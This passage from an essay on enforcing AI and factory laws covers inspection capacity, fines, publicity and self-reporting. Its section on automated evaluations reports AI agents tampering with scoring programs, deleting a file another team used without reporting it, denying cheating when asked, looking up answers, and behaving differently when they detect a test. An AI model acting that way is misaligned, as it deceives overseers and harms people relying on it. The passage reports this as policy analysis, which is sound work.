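Fixed hours also outlawed some relays that did little harm. In Hawick, in the Scottish Borders, each group of workers left the mill for at least three hours at a stretch. The local MP said this suited both owners and workers, and asked Parliament in 1850 to allow relays with a break of that length. Without such relays, he said, a third of the relay workers would lose their jobs. He added that river-powered mills could not keep fixed hours when floods, ice or drought stopped the wheels.

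Grey conceded that no law would be necessary if every mill were as orderly as those in Hawick. He still refused the amendment, partly because it would have permitted relays everywhere and partly because he wanted workers to have their evenings free. The three-hour break would also have been harder to check than common hours, since an inspector would have had to know which group each worker belonged to.

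The rule missed some harm too, because it limited working time but not effort. One mill owner told the Commons that machinery ran more than twice as fast as it had in 1815, so ten hours' work took far more effort in 1850.

The inspectors faced a similar choice over the rotating shafts that carried power to the machines. The 1844 Act required "secure" fencing around them. Owners argued that a shaft more than seven feet above the floor endangered nobody, but shafts near the ceiling caught people who were whitewashing or oiling. In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would require fencing at every height. Owners protested, and a milder circular let them choose how to protect the high shafts, but accidents did not decrease. In 1855 a third circular required a permanent casing below seven feet but did not define what counted as secure above that height. Anyone with a measuring rod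 could check the seven-foot line, but the shafts that owners least wanted to fence were above it, where the rule was vague.

### Which AI duties are quick to check

AI laws contain the same mixture of precise and open-ended duties. An inspector can check whether a firm keeps the logs the EU AI Act requires by asking for a particular day's entries. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of high-risk systems to take "appropriate and targeted" measures against risk, and deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Two experienced inspectors could examine the same firm and disagree about whether it had met either of these requirements.

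| Duty | How an inspector checks it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Post a notice that software scores applicants | Looks at the job advert: minutes | Whether applicants understand it, and whether the scores are fair |
| Keep a log of decisions | Asks for entries from chosen dates: an hour or two | Whether the decisions were right |
| Pass a fixed test with a stated pass mark | Runs the test: perhaps a day | Any harm that the test does not cover |
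| Manage risks "appropriately" | Reads documents, questions staff and forms a judgement: weeks or months | Whether a court would agree |

The times in the table are rough guesses, but differences of this size change what a small agency can do. The hypothetical agency with 20 inspectors can carry out 1,000 week-long inspections a year. If it checked only notices and logs, at half a day each, it could visit 10,000 of its 50,000 deployers a year, raising each deployer's chance of being inspected that year from 2% to 20%. If it instead judged each deployer's risk management, at two months each, it could inspect only 120 a year and would need more than 400 years to reach them all.

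Ten frontier developers would take up only a twelfth of that capacity, so open-ended duties suit frontier developers better than deployers. Such duties are also easier to justify for frontier developers, because nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do. A rule for deployers that depends on a judgement is likely to go unenforced. New York City's hiring law has this weakness, because an employer's duties depend on how much weight its recruiters give to a score, which an inspector cannot observe.

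A legislature can make some open-ended duties easier to check by requiring a specific event instead of a general quality. For example, a law could require recruiters to open each application before rejecting it, and require the software to record when they did so. An inspector could then find the employers whose recruiters opened and rejected 200 applications in ten minutes. But a recruiter who left each application open for a minute without reading it would still pass this check.

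Posted notices have a similar weakness. British mill owners had to hang up a summary of the factory law, and in 1850 Horner tried to have it written in language that workers would understand at once, with the important clauses underlined or in larger type. Martin recounts that the government's lawyers overruled Horner. An inspector could confirm in seconds that the summary was on the wall, whether or not any worker could understand it.

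Simple thresholds also help to decide which firms a law covers. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which cost roughly $100 million when policymakers first proposed that threshold in 2023. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, describe how such a threshold gradually takes in smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Newer models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations does not capture. Counting operations is still far easier than establishing whether a model is "dangerous", but somebody has to keep revising the threshold.

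### Model evaluations that run themselves

A fixed test is much more useful to a small staff when software can run it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, which publishes results from 17 sets of tests. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another example, in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

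Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, running each variant five times, for at least 125 runs per model and 2,500 in total. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. The scenarios are not a random sample of real work, so these figures do not predict how often a customer's agent will cheat. But every model faced the same tasks, so a gap this large suggests a real difference between the models.

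Writing the scenarios accounts for most of the cost. Gray Swan can rerun them on next month's model for little more than the price of computing and review, whereas a factory inspector's hundredth visit took about as long as the first. An authority that oversees ten frontier developers could test every model they release and retest them after every update. People still have to devise new attacks, and Gray Swan collects many of these from public competitions, which have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024.

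Public institutes are developing similar methods. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses a language model to read the full record of each test run and mark any point where the tested model broke the rules. All five leading models it examined cheated in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking the models afterwards was a poor substitute for reading the records, because their answers often did not acknowledge any cheating.

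NIST, the American standards agency, has searched old test records for the same problem. One form of cheating it describes is "solution contamination", in which an agent completes a task by finding information it was not supposed to have, such as a published answer. A test that records only the final result counts this as a success. An authority that set a pass mark for ability or safety without reading the records could therefore certify a model that passed by looking up the answers.

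### Why a pass may not describe the system in use

A model evaluation describes the version that the evaluators tested, and another version from the same company can behave very differently. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer then adds its own instructions, documents and software connections, any of which can change the model's behavior. A bank's chatbot may therefore do badly even if the underlying model passed every test.

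An inspector can reduce this problem by testing the product in use. For example, the inspector could send invented job applications through an employer's live system, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. If the log also records the software version used for each decision, the inspector can see whether the employer has changed the software since the last test.

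A company can also build a product to pass a known test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, as American regulators announced in 2015. The cars' software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect a laboratory test, and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official test was precise, repeatable and easy to apply, and the cars passed it for years. Researchers found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust fumes during ordinary driving.

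An AI developer can get a similar result without writing such software. If it trains a model on a test's questions, the score rises whether or not the model has improved in other ways. This can happen by accident when the questions are on the internet. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. But a legal test cannot be entirely secret, since Baron Parke's principle still applies and a firm should be able to know what the law forbids before an authority punishes it. An authority could publish the standard, the pass mark and some sample questions, and draw the questions for each inspection from a private collection that it regularly renews.

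Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Keeping the questions private does not solve this, because a model may detect an artificial situation even if the question is new to it. A bad result is still strong evidence of a problem, since a model is unlikely to cheat more when it detects a test. A good result is weaker evidence, so inspectors should compare it with records of real use.

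### Will AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier, two lawyers who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, argue that AI systems will soon do much of the work of compliance, including running evaluations, watching for incidents, preparing reports and answering regulators' questions. If so, a legislature could pass a strict law now and delay its effect until compliance is cheap. In their example, the law would take effect once a tool could determine whether the law covered a given model, with an error rate of no more than 1% in either direction and for no more than $10,000 per model.

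They acknowledge that some costs would remain. Software cannot guard a data centre, replace a test that requires human judgement or shorten a six-month waiting period. If a law takes effect only once a cheap tool exists, the danger it addresses may also arrive first.

The argument is most convincing for frontier developers, whose duties mostly involve work on computers. It matters less for an employer that has to post a notice, which is already cheap. For the New York City employers that paid for an audit and then kept it private, the main cost of compliance was probably the risk of being sued, which better software does not reduce.

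Automating compliance paperwork can make checking harder. A careful 80-page risk assessment used to be some evidence that people at the firm had thought about the risks, because it took them weeks to write. If software can produce one in minutes, it is much weaker evidence, and the inspector still has to read it. Firms can then more easily appear to meet a duty to manage risks "appropriately". Duties that leave a factual trace, such as a log entry or a test result, are less exposed to this problem, though firms can falsify those records too.

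Checking software also needs to be very accurate when violations are rare. Suppose an authority applies a tool with the 1% error rates in O'Keefe and Frazier's example to 50,000 deployers. If 30% of them break the rules, the tool flags 15,200 deployers, and nearly 98% of those are violators. If only 1% break the rules, it catches 495 of the 500 violators but also flags 495 compliant deployers, so half of its flags are wrong. At the 30% violation rate, the agency with 1,000 inspections a year would need about 15 years to follow up the results. It could find most violators but would still have too few people to confirm the findings and impose penalties.

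O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms using an approved compliance tool might face fewer inspections, unless they gave the tool false or incomplete information. But somebody would have to discover the false information, and a firm that is rarely inspected has more opportunity to supply it. A tool that errs on 1% of honest examples could also err far more often once thousands of firms have a reason to look for inputs that fool it.

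### Checking the checking software

The two public institutes check their own software in different ways. NIST's staff reviewed every case of successful cheating that it reported, which removes false accusations but does not show how many cases the software missed. The AI Security Institute compared its software with examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This estimates the misses, but only for kinds of cheating that people already knew how to spot. The AI Security Institute describes its results as lower bounds, and NIST warns that its tool may have overlooked some cases.

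A better estimate requires a back-check, in which people examine a random sample of the cases the software passed. Suppose software reads the records of 100,000 test runs and flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read all 2,000 and confirm cheating in 1,900. If they stopped there, the software would appear to be 95% accurate. But they also read 1,000 of the other 98,000, chosen at random, and find cheating in ten. That suggests the software missed about 980 cases, or a third of all the cheating, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800 because the estimate rests on only ten cases.

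If an authority uses a developer's language model to check that developer's products, the model may share the products' faults, and the developer knows more than the authority about how to influence it. Using two models from different companies, and sending the cases on which they disagree to a person, would reduce these risks.

If thousands of deployers relied on a handful of compliance tools, an authority could examine each tool closely, which it cannot do for each deployer. Two inspectors might spend a year on one tool and improve the checks at 5,000 employers. A mistake they missed would also affect all 5,000, and each employer would have a record showing that it had passed.

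## Penalties when inspections are rare

With half-day checks, the hypothetical agency's 20 inspectors could visit 10,000 of its 50,000 deployers a year, leaving 40,000 unvisited. A larger fine is the obvious way to influence the rest, because raising the legal penalty costs almost nothing.

### Replacing inspections with fines

The economist Gary Becker made the classic case for this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. Society's total loss from offences is then

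L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O.

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, f is the punishment, and p is the chance that an offender is convicted, which combines the inspection probability and the detection rate. The factor b measures how much of the punishment is a loss to society. It is more than 1 for prison, because the prisoner suffers and the public pays for the guards. It is about zero for a fine, because the government receives what the offender loses.

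Because catching people is expensive and fining them is nearly free, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. If offenders care only about their average gain or loss, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

Suppose a deployer gains $20,000 a year by breaking a rule, an inspection finds half of all violations, and each visit costs $3,400, as OSHA's did.

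| Visits a year | Chance of a visit | Cost of the visits | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | $340,000 | $20 million |
| 1,000 | 2% | $3.4 million | $2 million |
| 10,000 | 20% | $34 million | $200,000 |
| 50,000 | 100% | $170 million | $40,000 |

As before, 1,000 visits give a violator a 1% chance of being caught in a given year.

Becker's result depends on offenders' attitude to risk. If they dislike risk, a small chance of a ruinous fine deters them more than its average cost would suggest, which strengthens the case for rare, heavy fines. If they enjoy risk, the chance of conviction matters more to them than the size of the punishment, and the cheapest policy includes a fair amount of policing. Becker thought most real offenders enjoyed risk, because in American data on seven serious crimes the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of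 punishment. Company managers may not share that attitude.

### Where the argument fails

A firm cannot pay more than it has. A recruitment agency with $500,000 in assets would lose $500,000 instead of $2 million, so its expected penalty would be $5,000 a year and breaking the rule would still be profitable. Inspectors would have to visit such firms four times as often to deter them. A richer company can put itself in the same position by running the risky system through a subsidiary with few assets.

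Other firms can afford a fine but are hard to collect from. France's privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, €20 million in 2022. It added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not obeyed the regulator's order. The *Factories Act 1833* dealt with non-payment more directly by letting officers seize a mill owner's goods. If these did not cover the fine, he could go to prison for up to two months.

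Courts may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, as Becker pointed out. If a tenfold increase in the fine makes conviction a tenth as likely, the expected penalty does not change. His example is eighteenth-century England, where the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes but the authorities seldom carried it out.

Officials often avoid imposing fines. A $2 million fine for an employer that saved $20,000 looks out of proportion, and the official who imposes it will have to defend it. The EU AI Act requires penalties to be proportionate as well as dissuasive. Even ordinary fines can be rare. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 23 American authorities that regulated water pollution from paper mills. Mills in all 23 areas broke their limits between 1988 and 1996, but only eight authorities fined anyone.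 Eighteen issued formal orders or notices that carried no fine.

The last difficulty is that firms don't know their odds of being inspected. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) suggests that many managers may be unaware of OSHA's activities. Becker's cheapest policy, which combines few inspections with high fines, makes this worse. If 30% of deployers break the rules, the agency catches 150 of them a year with 1,000 visits but only 15 with 100, and few of the other 50,000 deployers would ever hear of a case.

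### Fines of £1 to £20

The 1833 Act had the opposite fault. Its fines of £1 to £20, which a court could reduce, were too small to deter. Section 43 allowed only one penalty for each type of offence per person per day, so an owner who overworked 20 children in one day owed the same as one who overworked a single child. If an overseer had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, section 30 required the court to convict the overseer instead.

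The wage figures from the late 1830s give a rough idea of what an owner could gain. Children old enough to work a full day had become 2s 6d a week more expensive. If an owner saved that much on each of 20 under-age children, he saved £130 a year. At £3 a time, the fine the Ashworths paid in 1837, he would have needed more than 43 convictions a year before obeying the law became cheaper. Even at the maximum of £20 he would have needed seven. (In many mills the spinners paid the children, so part of the saving would have been theirs.)

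No feasible number of inspectors could have made up for fines this small, and inspectors sometimes eased the penalties further. An entry from Burnley in July 1862, reproduced by The National Archives, records that one of the summonses against an employer was withdrawn on payment of costs "in consideration of the state of trade". The American Civil War had cut off Lancashire's cotton, and many mills were struggling.

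### Why firms comply when breaking the rules would pay

Most firms under a weak regulator follow the rules, even though these figures imply that nearly all would break them. In an average month, only a little over 2% of the paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's data were in violation, although few violations led to any sanction. But over nine years, 99 of the 217 mills broke a limit at least once.

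American chemical plants did even better. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, examined 508 large plants between 1995 and 2001. On average, the plants released 32% of the suspended solids their permits allowed. Some of that gap is probably a safety margin, because discharges vary from month to month and a plant that aimed exactly at its limit would often exceed it.

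Harrington's list of past offenders and tacit bargains between firms and regulators are two explanations for why firms comply when inspections are rare. Another is that a violator loses more than the fine. A fined mill may also get bad publicity and make the regulator more suspicious. Compliance can be cheap once a firm has bought the equipment, and some managers want to obey the law.

Earnhart and Friesen build this last motive into Becker's model. In a simplified version, a manager complies if

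p × F + z ≥ x,

where p is the chance of a fine, F its size, x the cost of complying and z the value the manager places on doing the right thing. They assume that z falls as the threat of punishment grows, because a manager who feels threatened takes less pride in complying. Suppose compliance costs $10,000 and the manager's pride in it is worth $11,000. With no enforcement, the firm complies. A weak regulator then arrives and creates an expected fine of $500, which reduces the pride to $8,000. The total is now $8,500, so the firm stops complying.

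The results fit this pattern. Raising either the chance of a sanction or its size was associated with more pollution where enforcement was weak. Where enforcement was strong, both reduced pollution, and the chance of a sanction had the larger effect. The study could not observe what managers felt, so it does not prove that resentment was the cause. Laboratory experiments, by contrast, have tended to find that the size of a penalty matters more than its likelihood. Still, the results are evidence against relying on a remote chance of a heavy fine, and they suggest that token enforcement can be worse than none.

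### Starting with a warning

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions to deal with both willing and unwilling firms. The regulator starts at the base, with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Well-meaning firms never meet the harsher sanctions, so they have no reason to feel insulted. Persuasion works on the others because they can see that harsher sanctions will follow. Most cases end at the base, where they cost the regulator least. Leonard Horner used a two-step version when he accepted an owner's promise and prosecuted if the owner broke it.

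The scheme depends on the regulator returning after a warning. A deployer that always breaks the rules would wait an average of 100 years for the hypothetical agency's warning and another 100 for its first fine. A firm that cares only about money can ignore the rule until it is warned, then comply, and lose no money. New York City's "education-first approach" to its hiring law has this weakness. The hypothetical agency could partly correct it by revisiting every deployer within a year of warning it. The agency catches 150 violators a year, so this would take 150 of its 1,000 visits.

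Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that a regulator cannot start with mild measures and escalate when the possible harm is catastrophic. They also argue that a firm may respond more to competitors or its internal culture than to the regulator. Escalation can also be unfair, because two firms that commit the same offence can receive different penalties if one is more cooperative.

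Frontier developers easily meet the first condition, because an authority can contact all of them every month. But they also have to believe that the authority would use the upper steps. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other firms' products may reasonably doubt that any official would order it off the market.

The lower steps may not do much by themselves either. Shimshack and Ward found that formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance. Agencies may still need such notices, because an official may have to send one before imposing a fine, but the finding is a reason to doubt that sending them alone improves compliance.

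### What one fine does to other firms

Shimshack and Ward's main finding is about the mills that were not fined. They used the monthly pollution reports that 217 large mills were legally required to submit, along with records of every inspection and sanction, to estimate how likely each mill was to break its limits. The estimates accounted for the mill's size, its past record, the season and inspectors' tendency to visit the worst offenders. Shimshack and Ward then compared each state's predicted violation rate after a fine with the rate their model predicted without one.

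One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. The first-year reduction ranged from 31% to 75% between states. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the average only to 67%. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine works mainly by changing the regulator's reputation. Mill operators were unsure whether their regulator was willing to punish anyone, and a fine on another mill in the state showed them that it was.

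The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling it would reduce them by roughly 7%. This is a serious problem for Becker's trade, because an agency that imposed half as many fines of twice the size would lose much more deterrence than it gained.

The estimate relies on the mills' own pollution reports, though reports filed when an inspector was present looked much like the others. A state that fines a mill may also be getting tougher in ways the data do not record, which could explain part of the drop. A simple comparison of years after a fine with other years gave a similar drop, 62%, but it would have the same problem.

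The conditions were also unusually favourable. Each authority had about nine mills, all in one industry, and had to inspect every one of them each year. Frontier developers resemble the mills closely. All of them would hear of the AI Office's first fine within hours, and they would probably learn more from it than from the tenth. A warehouse company that scores job applicants doesn't belong to such a close group, and it might never learn that New York had fined a bank.

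### Publicity as a penalty

A regulator can publicise penalties itself. In May 2009 OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. The Southeast office already used a $40,000 cutoff. In April 2009, for example, OSHA publicised $73,275 in penalties at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

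Matthew Johnson used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the one above the cutoff. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not try to stay below it. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at nearby workplaces in the same industry when the penalties were just above the cutoff and when they were just below it.

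A press release about one workplace's inspection led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper. Inspecting those workplaces would have had a smaller effect, since earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. The neighbouring workplaces also had fewer serious accidents.

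Johnson's 2017 draft estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The published figure is 210. The later figure probably includes improvements at more distant workplaces, since Johnson (2022), in slides also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, reports effects up to 50 kilometres from the publicised workplace. The estimate grew about fivefold between versions, so it should not be taken as exact, but even 40 is a large effect for a page of text, since that many inspections would cost $136,000 at $3,400 each.

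The effect appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby can demand safer conditions from their own employer if they have the bargaining power. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were healthy.

Publicity may work less well for AI rules. Rejected job applicants have no union and no continuing relationship with the employer, so news of a biased hiring tool gives them little to bargain with. Publicity could still help by informing employers. Many do not know that New York's law covers them, and a press release describing how a named company used its tool would tell them. The best places to send it would be the human resources trade press and law firms that advise employers. Frontier developers already receive constant press attention, so another announcement would probably add little unless it revealed something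 new.

### How large are AI penalties?

Three American states have set low maximum penalties for the largest AI companies. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same amounts for Illinois as for New York.

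Earlier drafts set higher penalties. Changes made to meet opponents' concerns cut the maximum in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Illinois's governor signed that state's law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

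The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, ties its maximums to a company's worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices.
- €15 million or 3% for most other violations, including those by deployers and by developers of general-purpose models.
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information.

The higher of the two figures applies to most companies, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized firms subject to the national authorities.

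New York City can charge up to $500 for a first violation of its hiring law and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. These sums are very small, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each missing notice to a candidate, which is the reverse of the one-penalty rule of 1833. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe $374,000.

The table shows how often an authority would have to inspect for the maximum fine to outweigh the gain from a violation. It assumes that inspections find half of all violations, that a frontier developer saves $400,000 a year by leaving a couple of compliance posts empty, and that a deployer saves $20,000. It also assumes that one euro equals one dollar.

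| Law and violator | Maximum fine | Inspection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developer | $1 million | 80% |
| New York State or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 80% |
| New York State or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 27% |
| EU, model developer with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 0.3% |
| New York City, one day's use | $500 | Impossible |
| New York City, 250 days' use | $374,000 | 11% |
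| EU, large employer | €15 million | 0.3% |
| EU, small employer with €2 million turnover | €60,000 | 67% |

An authority can inspect a few frontier developers every year, so 80% is achievable. But $400,000 is a small gain for such a company. If skipping a safety test brought a release forward and earned $10 million, a single $1 million fine could not deter it even if the state caught every violation. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but California's text does not define how to count violations. The EU's maximum fine would still be enough with a 7% chance of inspection.

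The EU's maximum fine of €15 million for deployers makes a 2% chance of inspection look like a stronger deterrent than it is. An authority that usually imposed 1% of that maximum would need to inspect 27% of large employers a year to deter them. For the small employer in the table, a 2% chance of inspection means an expected fine of only €600. The lower maximum for small firms protects them from ruin, but it also means that fines can't deter most of them.

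One of the smallest penalties may be among the most effective. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the text that the first chamber passed, a large frontier developer must file an annual disclosure statement or pay $1,000 for each day it is late. The responsible agency can impose the fine after a hearing, without a lawsuit by the Attorney General. It also publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can see who is missing. When detection is practically certain, a fine of $365,000 a year is enough to make a company file.

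### Fines imposed so far

The new AI laws have produced few public penalties, if any. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law do not take effect until January 2027. The AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026 and began with requests for information. New York City has announced no fine under its hiring law in more than three years. If employers respond to enforcement as paper mills do, they have concluded from this that they are unlikely to be fined.

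Regulators have instead used older laws. France and the Netherlands have both fined Clearview for breaking privacy law, and the Dutch fine, issued in 2024, was €30.5 million. Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million the same year over its handling of personal data in ChatGPT, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

The closest case to an ordinary deployer is iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. It paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The money was a settlement for more than 200 applicants, not a fine. The case began without an inspection, when a rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview.

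### Orders to withdraw or delete a system

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system, and the Commission can do the same for a general-purpose model. Such an order ends the gain from breaking the rule, and it works even on a firm that could not pay a large fine. It can be quite mild for a deployer, though. For example, an employer that has to stop using a hiring tool until someone audits it can go back to reading CVs.

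The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models or stop using face recognition. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security in its shops, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

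Deletion suits a small company with one tainted model better than a frontier developer. A frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and customers who did nothing wrong would lose it too, so officials will hesitate as they do over enormous fines. Officials would also struggle to confirm that a company has kept no copy, and they cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

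The FTC is investigating two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations of consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

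The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost over $18 million, six times the maximum New York State or Illinois can charge for a single violation.

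## Reports from firms and from people inside them

A regulator can set lower fines for firms that report their own violations than for firms that inspectors catch. Some firms will then come forward, and inspectors can spend their time on the others.

### Setting the price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount has to be. A firm that has broken a rule can stay silent and risk the penalty F, or it can report itself and pay a fixed charge r, after which nobody inspects it. If it cares only about money, it will report when

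r ≤ p × q × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, so the charge has to be only slightly lower. (The original model has no q, because it assumes that an inspection always finds the violation.)

With 1,000 visits among 50,000 deployers, the hypothetical agency has a 1% chance of catching any given violator, so a $2 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $20,000. Suppose the agency now lets any deployer that reports its own violation settle for $19,900.

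| Yearly gain from breaking the rule | If the deployer cannot settle | If it can settle for $19,900 |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Complies | Complies |
| $19,950 | Complies | Breaks the rule, reports itself and keeps $50 |
| $30,000 | Breaks the rule and keeps $10,000 on average | Breaks the rule, reports itself and keeps $10,100 |

Only the few deployers that gain between $19,900 and $20,000 behave differently, so deterrence barely changes, but the agency has less to do. If 30% of deployers break the rule and all of them report it, 35,000 are left, and 700 visits are enough to keep each one's chance of inspection at 2%. At OSHA's cost of $3,400 a visit, the 300 spare visits are worth about $1 million a year. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a known payment.

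The scheme works only if inspections continue after every violator has reported itself, because violators pay the charge only to avoid the risk of a visit. A finance ministry might reasonably question 700 visits that find nothing. But if p fell to 1%, a violator would pay at most $10,000 to settle. At 0.2% it would pay at most $2,000, and at zero it would pay nothing, because the expected penalty would also be zero.

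If the charge were $19,900, firms would stop confessing as soon as p dropped below 1.99%. A cautious agency would therefore set the charge well below the expected penalty and accept that a few more firms will break the rule and pay.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that some inspection is always worthwhile when firms can report themselves, even if inspections would otherwise cost more than they achieve. When the probability of inspection, p, is tiny, the charge for a reported violation is tiny too, so almost everyone breaks the rule and reports it. That leaves hardly anyone to inspect, so the first small amount of deterrence costs almost nothing.

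The model leaves out the agency's reputation. Paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study complied because they saw their regulator fine other mills. If every violator settles quietly, the agency never fines anyone, and firms may begin to doubt that it would impose the $2 million penalty.

It also lets a firm pay the charge every year and continue the violation, as if it were buying a permit. Most regulators want the violation to stop. If reporting required that, the deployer that gains $30,000 a year would lose by reporting even if the agency charged nothing, because silence earns it $10,000 a year on average. An amnesty that requires firms to stop will mostly attract those that broke a rule by mistake and have little to gain from continuing. A charge of $19,900 would also deter a firm with $500,000 in assets from reporting, since its expected penalty is only $5,000.

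### Polluters, pilots and injured workers

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered an amnesty of this kind since 1995. Its audit policy waives or reduces penalties for companies that discover a violation themselves, disclose it and correct it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations went on to comply better and pollute less, and that regulators shifted their enforcement effort elsewhere. An earlier draft of the paper found evidence that abnormal toxic releases fell at disclosing sites with clean records, but no such improvement at sites with a history of violations.

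Companies that were already improving may have been more willing to disclose. That matters little to an agency deciding which firms to inspect, because it only needs to know that disclosure by a firm with a good record predicts good behaviour. A bigger worry is that companies were more likely to use the policy for breaches of reporting requirements than for serious emissions. Large companies also used it more than small ones. If a minor confession leads to fewer inspections, a firm hiding something worse has a good reason to make one. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping firms that report themselves in its random selection for inspections.

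Pilots report their own mistakes in far greater numbers. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and survived, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the system the following year.

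NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. A pilot who files a report within ten days also avoids a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, provided it did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many from airline crews. These reports reveal hazards, but they cannot show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to file.

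A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar. Detection is likely and reporting carries no penalty, so under Kaplow and Shavell's condition the incentive to report is strongest. Nobody monitors an employer in this way when its software rejects older applicants.

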